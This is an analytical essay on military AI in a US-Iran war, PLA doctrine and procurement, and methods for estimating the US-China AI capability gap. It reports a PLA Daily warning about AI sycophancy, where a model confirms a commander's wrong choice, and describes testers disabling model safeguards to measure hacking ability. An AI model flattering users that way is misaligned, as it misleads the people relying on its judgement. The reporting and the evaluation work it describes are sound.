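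Journalists disagreed about what Claude did. The Washington Post's sources, as relayed in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, said that Maven "powered by Claude" suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and an order of priority. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) reports that Claude does not recommend targets directly. It describes Claude as an add-on that made the rest of the system easier to use, and says Maven could fuse data and assess bomb damage before any language model was connected to it.

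### The school at Minab

Outsiders learned the most about the targeting process from its worst known failure. On the first day of the war, a missile destroyed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, next to a Revolutionary Guard base. A UN mission counted 157 dead and other reports give about 175, most of them children.

The building had once belonged to the base. According to The New York Times (2026), satellite pictures showed that it had been separate since some time between 2013 and 2016, with its own entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a military target in the data it passed to Central Command. On 20 September, China's state broadcaster CCTV relayed a fuller American account in *五角大楼调查人员* ("Pentagon investigators", 2026). According to that account, an American analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded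 it in a system that wasn't connected to the main military database. Some Central Command staff also relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

Other accounts blame people. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises a CNN report in which three sources said officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", even though the alerts appeared inside the Pentagon's own target-development platform. This is hard to reconcile with the account in which staff expected the software to warn them, unless the two accounts concern different programs or people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school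 strike* argues that the base would have been a *deliberate target*, one that planners choose in advance, from a list Central Command had built over decades, and that AI mainly helps to find unknown or moving targets.

Bloomberg, however, reported that Maven had recommended the site. Both reports could be right, since a program that draws on an old list can repeat the list's mistakes. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry and the role of AI remained unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

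A higher image-recognition score might not have saved the school, because a model can correctly label a building without identifying who uses it. The analyst's note from 2019 would have helped, but the failure supports opposite advice about AI. Defense One concludes that Maven let planners move faster than people could validate the targets, which is a reason to slow down. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* points out that AI is supposed to close gaps between systems that do not communicate, which is a reason to buy more of it.

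### What Chinese officers wrote about Iran

The PLA expects a kind of war it calls *intelligentized warfare*, in which sensing, command and weapons all use AI. It describes this as the third stage of its modernisation, after mechanisation and "informationized" warfare.

*PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, presented the Iran war as the start of that third stage. According to Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, the newspaper called the war a "turning point" in a commentary. It said AI had for the first time been used throughout the cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to identifying targets, planning strikes and assessing them. It said this had "validated" the technology's value and urged the PLA to adopt it faster.

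"Validated" is too strong a word for the public evidence available in Beijing. The main accounts came from American officials, who had a reason to promote the technology because the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 included $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system. Soviet journals had similarly described American test programmes as a finished weapon.

The PLA's specialists were more careful. *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war*, a Breaking Defense opinion article by Tye Graham, a China researcher and retired US Army officer, collects their publications. Several of the writers work at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research institute. One of them, Xu Fangming, wrote on 13 April, about a week after the 38 days ended, that the war had sped up a shift from "human-led linear killing" to AI-enabled *kill webs*. A kill chain is a fixed sequence from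 sensor to commander to weapon, and it fails if an enemy breaks one link. In a kill web, many sensors, command posts and weapons share information, so others can take over when one is lost.

Kuang Lasheng, also of the Academy, argued that the data for the American algorithms came from years of human spying, technical collection, mapping of people's daily habits and rehearsals before the war. Kuang added that even powerful algorithms produce little of value from unreliable or outdated information. Other Academy theorists warned that stale or deceptive data undermine AI-assisted targeting. If they are right, the mistake at Minab was a foreseeable result of how such a system works.

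Chinese writers saw the American campaign's kill web as something to emulate, but they also found things to attack. As an offset, Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei recommended "systems guerrilla warfare", which means wearing the enemy down with cheap weapons and striking the points that hold its network together, without trying to match its aircraft and ships. Two authors at China's National Defense University listed data centres among the targets worth hitting. In May a think tank under the Ministry of State Security emphasized commercial cloud facilities, arguing that AI's growing role in targeting makes them military objectives.

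*PLA Daily* also carried warnings about AI's effect on its users. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June the newspaper published an article on models' tendency to agree with users even when the users are plainly wrong. Such a model could confirm a commander's existing choice and leave out the alternatives, and the article's author thought the danger far greater in an army than in daily life.

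### Did the war only confirm what the PLA believed?

Graham judges that the Iran war mostly reinforced ideas already behind the PLA's modernisation. Earlier Chinese research supports him. Before the war, researchers at the PLA's Rocket Force University of Engineering had described a targeting system much like Maven, which combined drone video, satellite pictures, signals and public reports. Chinese researchers had also studied how cheap rockets and drones exhaust expensive interceptors. Kumar (2026) likewise finds in *Chinese Lessons from the US-Israel-Iran War in 2026* that the war strengthened Beijing's belief that mass can offset better technology.

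The sceptical lessons from Iran also fit views that Chinese specialists already held. Two years earlier, *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) had surveyed Chinese experts' own writing on the technical obstacles to intelligentized warfare.

There are two reasons to discount the confirmation, though. The first is censorship. Chinese officers can usually write frankly about foreign wars, but commentators were using this one to vouch for a Chinese programme, and an officer who concluded from it that intelligentized warfare was a mistake would have had trouble publishing that in *PLA Daily*. The second is that the PLA had formed its view of modern war largely from earlier American campaigns. When it recognised its own concepts in a new one, it was partly looking at their source, as Soviet officers had been with AirLand Battle.

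Kumar writes that Beijing believes foreign agents deep inside the Iranian leadership made it possible to kill Iran's leaders. *PLA Daily* warned about internal sabotage, and the lesson gave a further push to the PLA's long-running campaigns for "absolute loyalty". The belief may be correct, but it also suited the party especially well because it required nothing new of anyone.

Chinese analysts outside the military institutes often wrote about subjects other than AI. Yang Zi, a researcher at RSIS in Singapore, found in *150 Days of Iran War* (2026) that they concentrated on President Trump's leadership, the shortage of American interceptors and the strains in American alliances. Analysts at a leading Chinese think tank thought the air campaign had succeeded at first, then lost its effect as Iranian resistance hardened and Iran moved to close the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the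 Gulf's oil. In *What the Iran War Taught China About Fighting the United States*, Ewers and Schiffer suggest China learned a similar lesson, that a state can impose huge costs without winning a battle. They cite no Chinese officers, so their article is better evidence of what Americans fear Beijing has learned than of what it has learned.

Whether an army concludes that the Iran campaign validated AI depends partly on how it measures success. The campaign will look impressive to an army that counts targets per day, but there is much less reason to be impressed if the measure is whether the bombing got the United States what it wanted, and faster targeting may have had little effect on that.

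### Published doctrine and actual practice

PLA writers often repeat themselves, so a count can show what the PLA wants its officers to hear. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, used Chinese keywords and nearby phrases to search more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority when it explicitly gave a human the final decision or responsibility for it.

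| *PLA Daily* articles | 2018 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| On AI | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Giving the human commander final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |

Lim stresses that the paper insists on human command more often as it writes more about AI, but the proportion of AI articles that do so has risen only slightly, from about 5% in 2018 to about 6% in 2025. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same years, so the paper's reassurances have grown more or less in step with its coverage of the subject. They look like a settled formula that neither enthusiasm for AI nor the first months of the Iran war displaced.

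Lim acknowledges that keyword counts show how often *PLA Daily* frames the issue in a particular way, and that they cannot replace a close reading of each article. The newspaper prints nothing without official approval, so it cannot reveal what officers privately think. Lim treats the counts as evidence of what the PLA has committed itself to saying. They cannot show whether a brigade staff working to a deadline checks what its software recommends.

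There is some reason to expect practice to drift from the formula, because officers whom the system distrusts are badly placed to overrule machines bought to correct them. In January 2026 the Ministry of National Defense announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Five of the six members Xi Jinping appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 are now gone. Lim argues that the purges and the rush to AI are both happening because Xi does not fully trust his commanders' competence, and that he hopes machines will make up for their shortcomings. Similarly, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), using different evidence, find in *China's Military AI Wish List* that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps.

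### How Americans read the PLA's purchases

American analysts have no Chinese war to study, so they work from purchasing records, research papers and exercises. Probasco and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many others were for ways to detect American ships and submarines, and some were for software to predict political crises from news and social media.

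The requests are a wish list, as the paper's title indicates. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments, and the researchers found none for a major weapon system. The data exclude classified purchases. The researchers did not count requests by type of technology or task, because many were too vague or covered several at once.

Contract awards are firmer evidence, because a supplier has agreed to build something. An earlier CSET study of 2,857 awards found that firms with no reported state ownership won 764, more than any other group. But a contract can produce a tool that nobody uses, as parts of Assault Breaker did.

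In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published an investigation based partly on military purchasing notices. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) lists the main notices, all of them for Chinese commercial models.

| Date of notice | What the PLA asked for |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system that could run Qwen and DeepSeek |
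| May 2026 | Four families of models, working on an internal network with no internet access, to help write software and build AI agents |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen to draft and check medical records |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek for a cyber training range, to support "intelligent attack" |

The notices are good evidence that the PLA wants to run ordinary commercial models itself, but much weaker evidence about its use of them in combat. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, and helping with medical records is very different from choosing targets. The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits showed a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

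The committees were arguing for tighter restrictions on Chinese AI models. In the report's foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party compare these models to Huawei's network equipment and DJI's drones, which spread through the United States before Washington acted. That aim explains why the investigators collected signs of Chinese strength and danger and had little reason to ask how many of the projects failed, though it does not make the purchasing notices false. The committees also wrote a classified annex, so some of their evidence may be stronger than what they published.

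Outsiders have trouble confirming even the documents. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported in October 2025 that dozens of procurement papers over six months had called for tools based on DeepSeek. Reuters saw the study early but could not verify all of the tenders (Taipei Times, 2025). The requests in CSET's collection have since disappeared from the internet. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* draws partly on patent applications, which show what engineers have thought of but not what the PLA uses. It states only that the PLA has "very likely" used a mix of foreign and domestic models for intelligence work.

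Analysts are tempted to draw large conclusions from military exercises. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), an article in the US Army War College's journal, concludes from a Chinese drill with uncrewed boats and from manoeuvres around Taiwan that China is systematically combining Western technology with Russian speed. Ruzic admits that he deduced this from visible signs because Chinese institutions are opaque, and those signs are the ones China chose to show.

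Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) give the opposite impression of the same army in *Peace Disease*, a report for the Washington think tank CSIS that appeared four days before the committees'. They start from the principle that equipment does not translate directly into military effectiveness. They interviewed sailors, pilots and soldiers from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt with the PLA directly, and concluded that it could face serious difficulty with *dynamic targeting*, which means quickly finding, hitting and assessing targets not planned in advance. Maven is supposed to be most useful for this task. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's December 2025 report on China also expected the PLA to struggle to coordinate strikes and damage assessment between its services.

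Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates, maintenance books and proficiency reports among the effects of corruption. A Chinese decision aid like Maven that learned from such records would recommend sending units that cannot do the job. Kuang's warning about unreliable data applies at least as well to the PLA's files as to the Pentagon's.

*Peace Disease* has an openly stated slant too. It looks for weaknesses because most work on the PLA looks for strengths, and nearly all its findings describe what "could" or "would likely" happen. Foreign crews who meet Chinese ships and aircraft at sea also see little of a headquarters, where most decision software would run. Still, the report examines whether the PLA could use what it buys, which purchasing records don't show. An American official who read only the committees' report would probably overestimate Chinese military AI, while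 one who read only *Peace Disease* might assume that habits formed in peacetime would survive the first weeks of a war.

### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine gives observers much better physical evidence than Maven does, because engineers can take apart captured drones and nobody has captured Maven. By spring 2025 Ukrainian forces had flown more than 1,000 combat missions with Bumblebee drones, which use AI to steer themselves in the last part of an attack. Russian technicians who examined captured Bumblebees praised the quality of the parts.

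Even with better evidence, people still give the machine too much credit. Ruzic emphasizes the Russian Lancet, a drone that costs about $30,000 to $35,000 and dives into its target. Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7 per cent for it by mid-2024, but Ruzic notes that secrecy prevents outsiders from checking how often it fails. The hit rate also reflects the work of a whole team. In a January 2026 strike he describes, a separate reconnaissance drone found the target and sent its coordinates before any Lancet arrived.

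Drawing on interviews in Ukraine, Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) also credit the results to "the crew", by which they mean soldiers, volunteers, charities and drone schools together. Ruzic agrees, and argues that other countries can borrow some of Ukraine's methods, such as having engineers work beside combat units, but cannot reproduce the whole system in peacetime because it depends on the threat of national destruction. An army that buys Ukrainian drones without the schools and the engineers would repeat the mistake of the navies that admired the aircraft carrier but could not run one. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times also said it left the final strike decision to a human operator.

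Jamestown Foundation's *Autonomous Battlefield* finds that the lessons Chinese observers have drawn from Ukraine are reshaping PLA planning, and that the PLA has relied heavily on drones in simulated operations against Taiwan. Defense One (2024) says the war also shaped the PLA's decision in April 2024 to split its Strategic Support Force into three forces, including one for information networks. The timing fits, but the PLA had put information networks at the centre of its strategy twenty years earlier, so the war may only have given it another reason for the change.

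### Whether AI made the difference

The results that American commanders cited in Iran have several possible causes. Ten days into the campaign, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 per cent and ballistic missile attacks by 90 per cent. Destroyed launchers would explain those declines, but so would an Iranian decision to save missiles for later. In July Iran was again attacking tankers and Arab states allied with the United States. Even if the strikes caused most of the decline, they followed years of spying and target collection, and the attackers had about 50,000 American personnel in the region as well as Israel's forces.

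If technology and skill multiply each other's effects, as Biddle argues they did in 1991, AI doesn't contribute a fixed share of the result. Maven is more useful to analysts who have studied Iran for a decade than to a new staff, and it may harm the work of a staff that trusts an old database. So a Chinese officer can't use the American rate of 1,000 targets a day to predict what similar software would do for the PLA, and an American can't infer from a Chinese order for DeepSeek how fast a Chinese headquarters would work.

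The Pentagon could in principle answer some of this. It could compare targets from its pre-war lists with those its staff found during the fighting, count how often analysts rejected a suggestion, and check how often they were right to. It could also rerun a few days of planning with older tools, as the Institute for Defense Analyses reran the Battle of 73 Easting. Outsiders don't have these records, so PLA planners must decide how much of this software to buy without knowing how many of the 13,000 targets it found.

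## How governments and laboratories estimate rival models

The PLA cannot try Maven, but much other AI is publicly available. American laboratories sell access to most of their models, and Chinese ones often release *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and test. This access should make a rival's model easier to judge than its army, but 2026 estimates of how far the same Chinese model trailed American ones ranged from two to eight months. This lag, usually given in months, is called the *capability gap*. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and they expect governments to disagree about how it changes the balance of power.

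### What each kind of evidence measures

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models directly by having them attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The result shows what a model achieved with particular tools and a fixed budget, and a tester who tried harder might get more out of it. UK AISI says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did nothing special to improve their performance. When a model stalls partway through the network, the institute also can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan.

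Most published comparisons use *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with known answers. They are cheap to run and let outsiders compare dozens of models, but published questions can end up in training data, and a model may then repeat a memorized answer instead of solving the task. Developers also choose which scores to advertise. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones.

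Leaked answers would explain that difference, but private benchmarks may also be harder. UK AISI used its own tests throughout and still found that the best open model of June 2026 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on the long network attack. So the gap probably depends partly on how long a task is.

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, outsiders can work out the *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Processing one token takes about two operations for each parameter in use, and learning from the result takes about four more. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek also reported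 about 2.66 million hours of work on Nvidia H800 chips, which were made for the Chinese market. The reported hours are consistent with this total if each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations a second, which an H800 can easily do.

Models trained with very different amounts of compute can perform about equally well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025, about 86 times as many as the 5.8 × 10²⁴ it estimates for Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot. Kimi came out half a year later and scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The Grok estimate is speculative, and Epoch AI gives no estimate for most of the closed models released since.

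Papers can show how a developer built a model, which is hard to learn by testing the model. But the developer decides what to include, and American frontier laboratories now rarely publish even a model's size.

Estimates based on chip supply cover secret projects as well as public ones. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China. These shares limit how many large models each country can train and how many users it can serve. But Chinese companies also rent computers abroad, and smuggled chips don't appear in import records. A seven-to-one ratio in computing capacity also can't be converted into a lead of a particular number of months.

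### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before answering. It matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding benchmarks at roughly a thirtieth of the price. Within a week DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, erasing nearly $600 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment".

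Much of the alarm came from news reports that DeepSeek had trained R1 for less than $6 million, while American companies were planning to spend tens of billions on data centres. That figure came from DeepSeek's paper on V3, the general model from which it built R1. The company published the V3 paper in late December, a month before the market fell. The R1 paper gave no cost. DeepSeek released the cost of R1's own training in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper.

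| What DeepSeek counted | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental first version of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Producing examples to train R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

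The $2 is an assumed rental price. The V3 paper states that its total leaves out earlier research and experiments. The total also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying chips. DeepSeek's arithmetic seems sound, since the chip-hours fit the size of the model, and nothing suggests that the company hid a larger training run. The investors mistakenly compared the cost of one successful run with an American company's whole budget.

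In an essay that January, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that the cost of reaching a given quality was already falling about fourfold a year. He judged that DeepSeek had nearly matched American models seven to ten months older for much less money, though the savings were far smaller than the press had reported. He thought V3 should have caused the surprise, because R1 was less impressive as engineering. He also repeated a report, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion.

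Amodei was a competitor, and his essay argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China. But his account of the costs has held up much better than investors'. By the summer, Nvidia was worth more than before its share price fell.

OpenAI gave two explanations for DeepSeek's progress within days of each other. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. The company also told the *Financial Times* it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Both could be partly true, but a developer that found the ideas itself could also find the next ones without waiting for a rival to release something new to copy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would keep a smaller lead than in previous years.

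In the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that the web pages V3 learned from contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It also disclosed for the first time that it had used Nvidia A100 chips, which the United States had banned from sale to China in 2022, to prepare for experiments on a smaller model. Some headlines then repeated January's mistake by reporting the cost of R1 as $294,000, the sum of the three R1 rows, which leaves out the cost of V3.

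R1 also shows how suddenly a measured gap can change. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts V3 level with Claude 3 Opus on one widely used index, nearly ten months behind when it was released. Less than four weeks later, R1 was only 130 days behind, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). The two sources use different indexes, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but most of the improvement was probably real. DeepSeek had less ground to make up in reasoning models than in general training because reasoning models were so new; OpenAI had begun selling its first, o1-preview, only in September 2024. The gap in overall scores did not show this.

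Public attention is a poor measure of ability. In late 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking improved on earlier open-weight models. Yet the model had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 had in its own.

### Distillation

OpenAI was accusing DeepSeek of *distillation*, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. The developer sends a strong model many questions, stores the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them, and trains its own model to produce the same text. DeepSeek demonstrated the method in the original R1 paper, where it tried two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had published. The model solved 47 per cent of the problems in a hard mathematics competition after training by trial and error, with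 rewards for correct answers, and about 73 per cent after training on answers that R1 had written.

Distillation narrows a gap without giving the follower the teacher's research ability. It also distorts the other estimates. The follower's compute and costs do not include what the teacher's developer spent, so the follower looks more efficient than it is. If the follower's questions to the teacher resembled those in public benchmarks, its scores probably overstate its ability as well. A gap kept narrow by distillation could also widen quickly if the teacher's owner cut off access, though owners find that hard to do when they have millions of customers.

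For the Reuters article *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. They showed that military researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to improve China's defence capabilities. This is fairly strong evidence that the practice exists, because the researchers described it themselves and had no obvious reason to invent it. Like the PLA's purchasing notices, it is weaker evidence of what military units use. Still, an American official who counted only Chinese chips and models would miss the American model outputs that these researchers also had to work with.

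### One model, several gaps

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had examined. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, and two of them were not public. It ran the model on rented cloud chips and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup.

CAISI then combined the results with a method that examiners use to compare students who have sat different papers. It assumes that each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the chance of success is

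p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the actual results, and CAISI gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On the resulting scale, 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as good as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

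DeepSeek's own benchmarks put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6, which was only two months old. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in a mathematics competition, by 97 per cent to 92, and nearly tied with it on graduate science questions. But on an unpublished test of translating programs from one programming language to another, it scored 44 per cent to Opus 4.6's 60. Other testers reached results in between.

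| Who measured DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kind of test | Comparable American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Benchmarks it selected | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | A general index | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| UK AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI | Attack on a simulated network | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
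| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

CAISI's figure is the best guide to how V4 Pro would do on unfamiliar work, because a developer can't prepare for tests it has not seen. But CAISI chose to weight the tests equally, and including more mathematics would probably have narrowed V4 Pro's gap. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from only a sample of the tasks. It is part of a government that is competing with China, though choosing the benchmarks in advance gave it less room to favour American models.

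The two best-known recent estimates of the gap between open and closed models differ partly because they assessed different models. On 3 December 2026, Raschka put the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for Epoch AI in October, assessed GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out only on 4 November, after Barry's estimate.

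Epoch AI used an index of cybersecurity tests, on which GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Raschka instead used a general index, found the first closed model on public sale to reach Kimi's score, and counted the days since its release. By this method the gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out and 93 days a month later. Neither model had changed, but the count rises every day until someone publishes a better open model.

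Even one organisation's estimates vary with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists average gaps of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, but about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The four-month gap equalled about 8 points on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI took more than eight months to improve by roughly that much, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, so the same gap in points can correspond to different numbers of months.

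Reactions to new releases have varied much more than the measurements. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". The German broadcaster DW wrote that China had gone from as much as five years behind to a few months. None of the measurements here put the gap near five years, which suggests that perceptions of the gap changed more than the gap itself. Raschka later measured Kimi K3 as 95 days behind when its weights came out.

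A week after Kimi K3's release, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test of the model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found it well behind the best American models at hacking. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In an attack on a simulated network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. The results are preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the two institutes could run, and because Kimi K3's overall score came from a single benchmark.

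The testers switched off the American models' safeguards so that the models would not refuse to attack. That is the right way to compare what the models can do, but only a friendly government can arrange it. Chinese officials making the same comparison would have to use the versions on sale, which refuse some of the tasks, and could easily conclude that the American lead was smaller than the testers found. This is one way two governments could disagree about the gap, as Rendall and colleagues expect, even if both tested properly.

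### Models that nobody outside can test

All the gaps above start from the day a closed model went on sale. Laboratories finish models well before then, and Raschka notes that they may have reached his starting scores earlier, in private. For example, investors compared R1 with o1 in January 2025, although OpenAI had already announced o1's successor, o3, on 20 December. OpenAI did not release o3 until 16 April, and until then outsiders had little beyond the company's own word about how good it was.

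The usual methods do not work on an unreleased model. Outsiders cannot give it tasks or run benchmarks on it, and the developer seldom publishes a paper about it. Epoch AI's data, for example, lists an "AI co-mathematician" from Google DeepMind as unreleased and gives no score for it. Outsiders can still use chip supply to estimate roughly what a laboratory could have trained, but not what it did train. If laboratories published their pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, outsiders would have one more clue.

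Estimates that leave out unreleased models probably understate the American lead. A company that gives its weights away has less reason to hold a model back than one that sells access to it, and most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. But Chinese companies have private models too, and nobody has measured how long either side waits before releasing a model.

One outside group, METR, has been allowed inside a laboratory. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests advanced models, sent staff to Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. Using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, they estimated that scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. Other reasonable calculations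 gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

A gap measured in months represents more progress when the leaders are improving faster. If they are improving 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast as before, a rival three months behind them has as much to make up as one that was four to six months behind in 2025.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure which was right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in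 2027*, nevertheless extended the trend and wrote that AI able to improve itself might be less than a year away, though he called the extrapolation naive.

Anthropic's reports show how much a public version can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the company's numbers that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's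 early warning threshold. A rival laboratory that read only the public report could not have told how close to two Anthropic's estimate was.

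## Why estimates run too high or too low

Anyone who read only Anthropic's public risk report would have underestimated the company's speed, while investors who sold Nvidia shares after R1's release overestimated how cheaply DeepSeek worked. Both groups had accurate information, but an observer can still go wrong by starting from a poor guess or by misjudging how often a rival without the capability would produce the same evidence. Probability theory can be used to calculate how much the second mistake matters.

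### What a demonstration is worth

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival can fly a swarm of drones without pilots. The rival then gives an impressive demonstration. A rival with the capability would do so 90 per cent of the time. A rival without it might still manage one 30 per cent of the time, by rehearsing, choosing easy conditions or having hidden operators do the work. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives, gives the analyst's new belief:

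(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%

In a hypothetical group of 100 such rivals, 20 have the capability, and 18 of those give a demonstration. Of the 80 that lack it, 24 also give one. The analyst therefore sees 42 demonstrations, of which 18 are genuine.

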